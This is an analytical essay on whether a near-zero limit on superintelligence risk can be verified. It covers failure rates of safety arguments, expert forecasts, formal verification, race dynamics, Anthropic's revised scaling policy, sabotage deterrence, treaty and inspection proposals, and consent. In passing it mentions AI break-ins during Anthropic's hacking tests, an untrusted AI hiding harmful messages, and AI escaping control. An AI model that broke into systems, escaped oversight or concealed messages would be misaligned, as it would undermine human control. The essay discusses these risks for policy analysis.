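A particle collider probably belongs near the top of this table or above it, because even if the physicists' argument failed, the Earth would be destroyed only if something very strange were also true. Superintelligence belongs lower down, because many specialists expect several per cent or more of existential risk by default. If the argument that a system is safe turned out to be mistaken, a disaster could follow without anything so strange being true.

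### How often careful arguments fail

Few kinds of argument are wrong less often than once in 33,000 times. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on getting them right. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some code for the proof checker Lean. By mid-November, about a month later, three of the papers without Lean code, or nearly 1% of them, had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

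The collider debate shows how a serious flaw can survive expert review. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on the risk from killer strangelets. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the wider case for its safety. The physicists had cited the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where a planet has survived, so we would see the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

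According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's collider was less than 10^−40. Such a number can be calculated correctly and still be useless as an estimate of the risk, because any human argument is far more likely than that to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another used metric. An argument that a superintelligence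 will stay under control could fail in any of these ways, and its theory would be much weaker than Kelvin's.

People who find this reasoning too pessimistic raise several objections. One is that a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. That is true of a moderate estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another is that the reasoning forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it. AI developers can't give this answer, because researchers have described many plausible mechanisms. A third objection is that Ord and colleagues may be wrong. They point out that even if there is a 90% chance that they are, the risk in their one-in-a-million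 example falls only to about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. In the safety report for CERN's collider, physicists argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A 10% chance of catastrophe in that case makes the total risk one in ten million, well within the Compton threshold. But if the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, the total rises to one in 100,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a "red" team argue that the danger is real against a "blue" team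 making an objective assessment, and checking whether a theory correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents. AI developers could start checking their theories this way now. A theory of AI behaviour that failed to predict the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests would be a poor basis for a claim about superintelligence.

### What experts' numbers can establish

Officials might ask experts to estimate the risk, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there have been no past transitions to superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The experts' estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor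 regard as guesswork made to look precise.

They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill at forecasting very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each of them three in a million, and none happens. Even if the first forecaster's estimates were right, there was a 37% chance that none would happen, so the record gives us little reason to prefer the second forecaster.

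Studies of forecasting support much of this criticism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates of the risk from AI hardly converged. For a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Weeks of discussion moved neither group far. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since over the next thousand years the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction but also a large fall in population or wellbeing.

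The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 2% when they replied in percentages, but about one in 30 million when they replied in odds after seeing examples of other rare events. The first answer is thousands of times higher than the Compton threshold, and the second is about 90 times lower.

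Policymakers should not ignore such estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch that destroyed it. People have to work with rough and contested probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. A government that refuses to use any estimate of the risk from AI will still either allow the technology or forbid it.

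Rough estimates are also much better at showing that a limit has been broken than that it has been met. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the people who put the risk at 10% are right, and otherwise no risk at all. The official's overall estimate is 0.1%, more than 300 times the Compton threshold of three in a million. To get below the threshold, the official would have to give those people less than a three-in-100,000 chance of being right. Few honest observers could be so sure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. An official who is that unsure can't report a risk as low as the threshold.

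### What "guaranteed safe" AI would guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace this kind of judgement with proof. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, requires a developer to supply three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be absolute, for instance that two parts of a power station never run at the same time, or it may be a bound on a probability, which a limit of three in a million would need.

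The main doubt is whether the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but its guarantee covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only to about 40%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to convince us that the model matches reality.

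*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. Dickson had argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas the best simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The reply proposes a narrower test, which would compare each protein a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus into a cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, but every error would be on the safe side. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged.

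The same reply proposes a way to use an AI that people don't trust. If a proof shows that the AI's answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so it can't hide a harmful message by choosing among several correct answers.

These are good answers for an electrical grid or a DNA synthesiser, where scientists know which quantities matter. Loss of control is harder because nobody has specified what it means for people to remain in control, let alone built a model of the world that errs on the side of caution about it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, promises neither complete safety nor a solution for every system. It focuses on AI that could do serious harm but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Superintelligence would probably exceed that limit, so the approach could help with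 the early steps of recursive self-improvement but probably couldn't certify the result.

A British programme has also narrowed its aims. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director described moving from the control of physical systems to a broader set of tools for software, hardware and other areas. Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on those tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA presents the change as a response to rapid progress in AI. The change also moves the programme towards problems that are easier to specify.

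### Whether AI-written proofs change this

Proofs now take much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such work used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most software. The objection that guaranteed safe AI requires proofs that are too laborious is now much weaker.

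The remaining difficulty is that a checker such as Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena advises readers to run several tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) studied the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. They found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch does not make the Lean proof invalid, but it means that checking the Lean proof does not establish that the written one is correct.

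Translating "people stay in control" into a formula will be harder than translating mathematics, where every term has a definition and translation can still go wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation, and machine checking nearly eliminates only the last. If each of the three had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a safety argument, checking would lower the total chance of a flaw from about 0.3% to 0.2%. Dickson similarly predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds to the computability results by arguing that any sound verification system will fail to certify some cases, however much computing power it has.

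Proofs that are easy to produce could still make a transition safer. Verified software would make it harder for an AI to escape and, if it did, to break into other systems. But proofs would not have prevented the intrusions during Anthropic's hacking tests unless someone had thought to include the network settings in them.

### Whether the limit is a ban in disguise

If no test, argument, survey or proof can show that the risk is as low as three in a million, a rule that requires showing this forbids superintelligence altogether. Critics say the rule's supporters should then call it a ban. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes this argument in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate about the Statement on Superintelligence.

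Ball argues that regulators normally ask for positive statements rather than proof of a negative. The American aviation authority, for example, asks whether a plane's turbine blades meet a certain standard, but doesn't make the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. Ball can't see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also thinks that researchers can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. A ban would therefore either prevent the research needed to justify lifting it or reserve that research for one approved group, which Ball considers itself dangerous.

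Tegmark replies that other industries already put the burden of proof on the maker. A drug company has to measure a medicine's benefits and side effects and persuade independent experts that it is worth approving. The builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate the risk of a meltdown. He argues that the law could begin with one light requirement for AI companies, a good quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the government, without defining superintelligence or telling companies how to make it safe. Companies would then compete to meet the standard, as drug companies do, and would spend far more on safety than the roughly 1% that Tegmark thinks they spend now.

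Tegmark's thalidomide example is more useful once its facts are corrected. He said that the drug had left over 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. The true figure was about 10,000 worldwide. Very few of them were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. She could refuse it without showing that it was harmful, because the company hadn't shown that it was safe.

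The comparison supports Tegmark on who should provide the evidence, but it doesn't show that AI companies could ever provide enough. Drug companies can provide enough because they can test a medicine on thousands of people, and harm to some of them needn't end the trial for the rest. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it, the risk of death is probably below 0.1%. Aircraft makers can claim far lower risks because they know how often each part fails and can check the total against decades of flights. A company with a new AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates.

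Ball prefers to rely mainly on lawsuits after harm occurs, with standards that develop from experience. Tegmark asks whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball concedes that liability doesn't work for such a risk, and that extreme risks are a classic case for other kinds of policy. But he considers this one very unlikely, putting the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. That is about 33 times the Compton threshold, so under a near-zero standard, even this estimate from an opponent of the ban is a reason not to go ahead.

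Ball's objection gets some of its force from the word "ban", which suggests a permanent decision. The Statement on Superintelligence does ask for a prohibition, but one that can be lifted. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone could ever gather the evidence needed to lift it, and on how much people would lose by waiting. Ball's objection also applies to much looser limits. Showing that a risk is below 1% takes about 300 representative trials, and nobody can run those either. Someone who rejects the Compton threshold only because nobody can verify it should, for now, reject a 1% limit too.

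### A number that can't be proved

Not all supporters of the threshold think anyone could prove it had been met. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the accepted risk to stay near three in a million, write in the same paper that complete assurances for chips, computer systems and AI systems could be intractable. They recommend several imperfect layers of protection instead. This is consistent with their threshold, because the layers could in principle keep the risk that low, but nobody could confirm that they did without knowing how often they fail together.

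For Hendrycks and colleagues, the number mainly describes an attitude to risk, in contrast to the gambling they fear in an AI race. It can serve that purpose even if nobody can prove that the limit has been met. A government that took it seriously would reject any project whose own managers put the risk at 5%, and would expect companies to justify going ahead rather than critics to justify stopping. It would also fund research into a second, independent argument for safety once the first had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, because that would be worth far more than making the first more precise.

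In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. The aim has changed how engineers design junctions and crash barriers, but Sweden has never achieved it and has kept its roads open anyway. If three in a million is an aim of the same kind, a company that had reduced the risk to 0.1% and could get it no lower might be allowed to proceed. The real limit would then be whatever officials were willing to accept at the time. If the number is binding, Ball is right that it amounts to a ban until the evidence improves, and its supporters should defend it as one.

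A regulator could avoid part of this dilemma by specifying the required evidence instead of the number. The rule might require two safety arguments that share no important assumption, each of which a well-funded opposing team had tried hard to refute without success. It might also forbid a launch while any known route to disaster remained open. Nobody could meet such a rule today, but developers would know what they had to produce. Meeting it would not prove that the risk was below three in a million, but the risk could be that low if the arguments really were independent.

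## Keeping the limit when rivals do not

Strict rules about evidence bind only the developers who accept them. If only careful developers obey a near-zero limit, a careless one may build superintelligence first, and the total risk could be higher than if a careful developer had gone ahead. Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen even without him, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

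### Five per cent against twelve

Suppose a developer thinks its own project carries a 5% existential risk, and that if it holds back, there is a 60% chance that a rival will launch at a risk of 20%. Holding back then leaves a 12% risk (0.6 × 0.2), so going ahead looks safer. The developer would proceed at over 16,000 times the Compton threshold, believing that it was protecting the world.

More generally, if the developer's own risk is p, the rival's risk is s and the chance that the rival launches is q, the argument favours launching whenever

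p < q × s.

The formula sets no upper limit on p. If a rival were certain to launch at a 50% risk, the same reasoning would justify launching at 49%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a successful launch stops the rival. If the rival is just as likely to launch afterwards, going ahead carries a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12, or about 16%, which is higher than the 12% risk of holding back. Going ahead reduces the total risk only if a successful launch has at least a 39% chance of stopping the rival. Stopping a rival in another country would probably mean using superintelligence to control what that country does. The developer would then be proposing to dominate its rivals, and the 5% may not include the dangers of doing so.

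Developers are also likely to underestimate their own risk, because they chose the safeguards and have a lot of money at stake. In this example, the case for launching fails if the true risk is above 12%. Even if developers are unbiased, a mistaken launch becomes more likely when there are several of them. Suppose the true risk is 15%, and each of five developers is independently and equally likely to estimate it at 5%, 15% or 25%. If any developer who estimates 5% launches, the chance of at least one launch is 87%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which the most optimistic party decides for everybody because any one of them can act alone.

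A developer that builds also speeds up its rival. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American AI companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. So a developer that cites its rival's progress as a reason to build may have caused some of that progress. If the rival's chance of launching would have been only 20% without the developer's work, holding back from the start would have left a risk of 4%, which is less than 5%. Stopping unilaterally might still not solve the problem, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause.

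Finally, the rival can make the same argument. If two developers each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, they can't both be right. Each one's preparations also raise the other's estimate of q, so the 60% is partly a result of developers acting on this argument.

In the example, the developer should launch only if it thinks the rival has more than a 25% chance of launching (5% divided by 20%). Two developers who care only about avoiding catastrophe would therefore both hold back if each were confident enough that the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. But if the developers also want the power or profit of being first, their situation becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma.

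Even imperfect enforcement could provide the missing confidence. A scheme that prevented 60% of the rival's launches would cut q from 60% to 24%, just low enough to make restraint the safer choice. But the world would still face a 4.8% risk. To bring that risk below three in a million, the scheme would have to prevent all but about one in 40,000 launches. No known form of enforcement is that reliable, so a near-zero limit on each developer can't guarantee a near-zero risk for the world.

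### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a form of the lesser-risk argument. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

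In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company had hoped to persuade governments and competitors with evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether one had. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Meanwhile, American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

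Under the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. A single careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, and Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

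The policy therefore relaxes its limit in the case where a limit is hardest to keep. Anthropic cites the difficulty of stopping state hackers alone, which is a good reason to ask governments for help. But it also cites uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous, and that is a poor reason to weaken a promise to pause, because a near-zero standard requires the developer to show that the risk is low. Anthropic does say it applied the stricter safeguards in the unclear cases it had met so far.

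Anthropic has supported limits that would bind every company. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. A company can consistently want a common rule that it won't follow alone. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it will sometimes stop without such a rule, but a long pause would require a lead much larger than six weeks.

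### The statement against Anthropic

Critics doubt that Anthropic is being held back by its rivals. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

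The signatories include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Max Tegmark signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The center's announcement also says that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and puts the proceeds of the share sale at more than $81 billion.

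Warning of a danger while racing towards it is not a contradiction, since the lesser-risk argument is a case for doing both. The charge is justified only if the argument is wrong or if Anthropic is applying it to numbers that favour itself. The share sale makes the second possibility more likely, because shareholders now stand to lose a great deal from a pause. The word "quietly" is less fair, given that Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day it took effect. The statement also doesn't solve the original problem, because competitors could continue even if Anthropic accepted every criticism and stopped. The signatories themselves describe those competitors as racing to build superintelligence too.

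### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In their account, a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. States will therefore disable such projects before they finish, and a state that expects this has little reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

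Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on a developer's messages, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power systems, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be a wider conflict. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the steps in advance, put data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first.

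The weakest point is knowing when to act. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for the plan. A missile attack is unmistakable, but an intelligence recursion could begin as a change to the software on chips already in use. Spies might miss it or mistake ordinary research for it. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines, set where states can detect a violation earlier.

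Another difficulty is that deterrence requires the target to know that someone is willing to strike, and covert sabotage can hide this. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the unpredictability of training runs an advantage, since a developer may mistake sabotage for a fault. But a developer who blames a fault will repair it and try again, so covert sabotage can delay a project without deterring the developer.

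Deterrence also sets no particular limit on risk. Each state strikes when it finds a rival's project intolerable, and a government that accepts a 5% risk from its own project may tolerate the same risk from a rival's. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues present the standoff as temporary. They hope it will give states time to agree on a slow recursion under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk.

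### A treaty on chips and research

They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be unenforceable. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that includes both. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, and tries to bring in every other country.

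The draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed freely |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. People could still use existing models. To check compliance, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

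Limits on computing are not enough, because better algorithms get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run just above today's prohibited level would need fewer than 10^22 operations, too few to require approval. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to do the training. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This would be manageable if, as Scher and colleagues estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

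The treaty is weakest here. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and keep it secret. Timing is also a problem. The draft, published in November 2025, calls for a stop before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that the coalition would also need far more intrusive controls on how people use existing models. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate. A treaty signed now would probably need some of those controls from the start.

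The paper concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist, and proposes building up to the treaty in stages. It also accepts that the treaty might fail, leaving leaders to choose between tolerating a rival's secret project and starting their own. That choice would raise the lesser-risk argument again, but leaders would know less about the rival than before.

### Inspectors inside the companies

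Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think governments could verify a slowdown without new technology. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. This approach would not depend on monitoring devices for chips. Sceptics say nobody can yet build one that protects trade secrets and that a hostile state can't fool.

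AI companies already keep detailed logs, and many record what employees type. Inspectors could use AI to search this material, then look closely at the jobs that use the most computing power. They could check that no AI was starting training runs by itself or working unsupervised for longer than the agreement allowed. Inspection is therefore better suited to preventing an intelligence explosion than a limit on the size of training runs, which would miss recursive self-improvement through many small experiments. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

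Companies would object to showing their secrets to a foreign rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies already lose secrets through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hacking. This is plausible, but inspection would still be least attractive to whoever is ahead, because if the agreement collapsed after a year, the side that had been behind would have learned a great deal. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman also found, in a mathematical model of an AI race, that teams may take greater risks when they know how close their competitors are. Inspection should therefore come with a binding limit from the first day.

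Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Soviet inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Research is harder to inspect. Even METR's investigators, who worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation, remained very uncertain about what they had seen. Inspectors could probably detect a large forbidden training run but would find it much harder to judge whether permitted work was moving towards a recursion. They might also never enter a laboratory that a state had built in secret with chips it stockpiled before the agreement.

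These plans overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. The treaty permits coalition members to disrupt a project that ignores sanctions, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states don't attack harmless data centres. Choussat and Khoja, who credit Hendrycks with the idea of whole-lab inspection, would fall back on export controls and sabotage if a country refused to admit inspectors. Inspection seems the best place to begin because an assurance game requires each side to have evidence that the other is keeping to the limit. But inspection can't work without some penalty for a country that refuses it.

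### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a less demanding first step. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

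The G20 is a sensible place to try, since both the United States and China belong to it. Agreed disclosure rules could also give governments some of the information they would need for a stricter treaty. But a principle that humans must keep control doesn't specify how much risk of losing control is acceptable, and a state could sign it while continuing to race. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits, published on the same day, have a similar gap. The compact could change the calculation of a developer who fears a rival only if it included independent checks inside the leading companies of both countries.

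### Whether enforcement brings war or tyranny

A state that bombs a data centre may start a war, and Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and the world has so far survived the spread of nuclear weapons. This history is a reason not to assume that only force can prevent disaster. It also suggests that governments may not carry out threats of preventive attack, which would make deterrence less credible.

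Defenders of enforcement reply that an uncontrolled race may lead to war anyway, because states that can't see what a rival is doing will attack out of fear. The risk from war also has to be added to the risk from AI. Suppose enforcement cuts the risk from a rival's launch from 12% to 4.8% but adds a 5% chance of a major war, and one such war in ten would be an existential catastrophe. War then adds 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, far less than the 7.2 points that enforcement removes. This example supports enforcement, though it omits the deaths in a war that humanity survived. But the added 0.5% is more than 1,600 times the Compton threshold, which is a problem for the near-zero standard. Anyone who enforces the standard by force has to accept a risk that the standard would never allow a developer to take, in order to lower the total risk.

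The fear of tyranny applies mainly to the treaty, which would gather AI chips in monitored sites and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research without becoming dictatorships, and shared international control and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger further.

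The reply is convincing about the first years of a treaty but less so about later decades, because the surveillance would have to spread as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, and offer the ban on research as the way to avoid it. The risk of tyranny therefore depends on how well that ban works. If research continues despite the ban, governments will have to choose between watching far more people and letting the limit lapse, so a treaty should state in advance which powers they may never use to enforce it.

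## Deciding who may accept the risk

A government with the power to enforce a limit on AI risk doesn't automatically have the right to choose that limit for everyone else. How large a risk is worth taking is a separate question from who may take it on behalf of other people. A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth its dangers and still have no right to perform it on a patient who refuses. Equally, a patient who understands the dangers may agree to an operation that is probably a mistake. Bostrom's surgery comparison deals only with whether the risk is worth taking, since a real surgeon would also have to ask the patient.

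### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. He grants that a new model could do far more good than a slightly shorter taxi ride. But Altman was risking eight billion lives instead of four, had no reliable estimate of the risk, and, unlike the driver, had asked almost none of those people for permission.

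Häggström thinks informed consent, which doctors need before they treat a patient, is poorly suited to decisions about a risk to everyone. If everyone on Earth has to agree, one person can stop a project, and the rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people rich. If only some people have to agree, those who refuse bear the risk against their will. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this second rule shouldn't be called informed consent, because it gives individuals no right to opt out.

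Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the risk. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum.

That condition is hard to meet. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18. If only adults vote but everyone counts towards the total, a bare majority would require about 71% of all adults to vote in favor, and a 60% majority would require 85%. Many adults also live under governments that don't hold free elections. An American election would be much easier to arrange, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

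### Deaths during the delay

Waiting may also lead to the deaths of people who have not agreed to wait. At present death rates, a year's delay could result in up to 62 million deaths if superintelligence would have prevented every one. A majority that votes against a launch would therefore also be making a decision about other people's lives.

One answer is that disease and old age already threaten these people, whereas a launch would expose them to a new danger, and most of us think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. This argument supports a company's decision not to build superintelligence better than it supports a government's ban on building it, because a ban actively keeps a possible cure from people who want it.

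Someone with a terminal illness can reasonably ask to try an unapproved drug, because she is the one who may be harmed, but she can't insist that her neighbours take it with her. Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so her illness gives her no right to a launch that other people refuse. The deaths that would occur during a delay still matter when people decide how long to wait.

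Voters can reconsider a refusal the following year, but they can't reverse a launch that kills everyone. This is a good reason to require more than a simple majority for a launch. But a delay is just as final for those who die during it, so it would be hard to justify a threshold so high that a small group could block a launch forever.

### Consenting for other people

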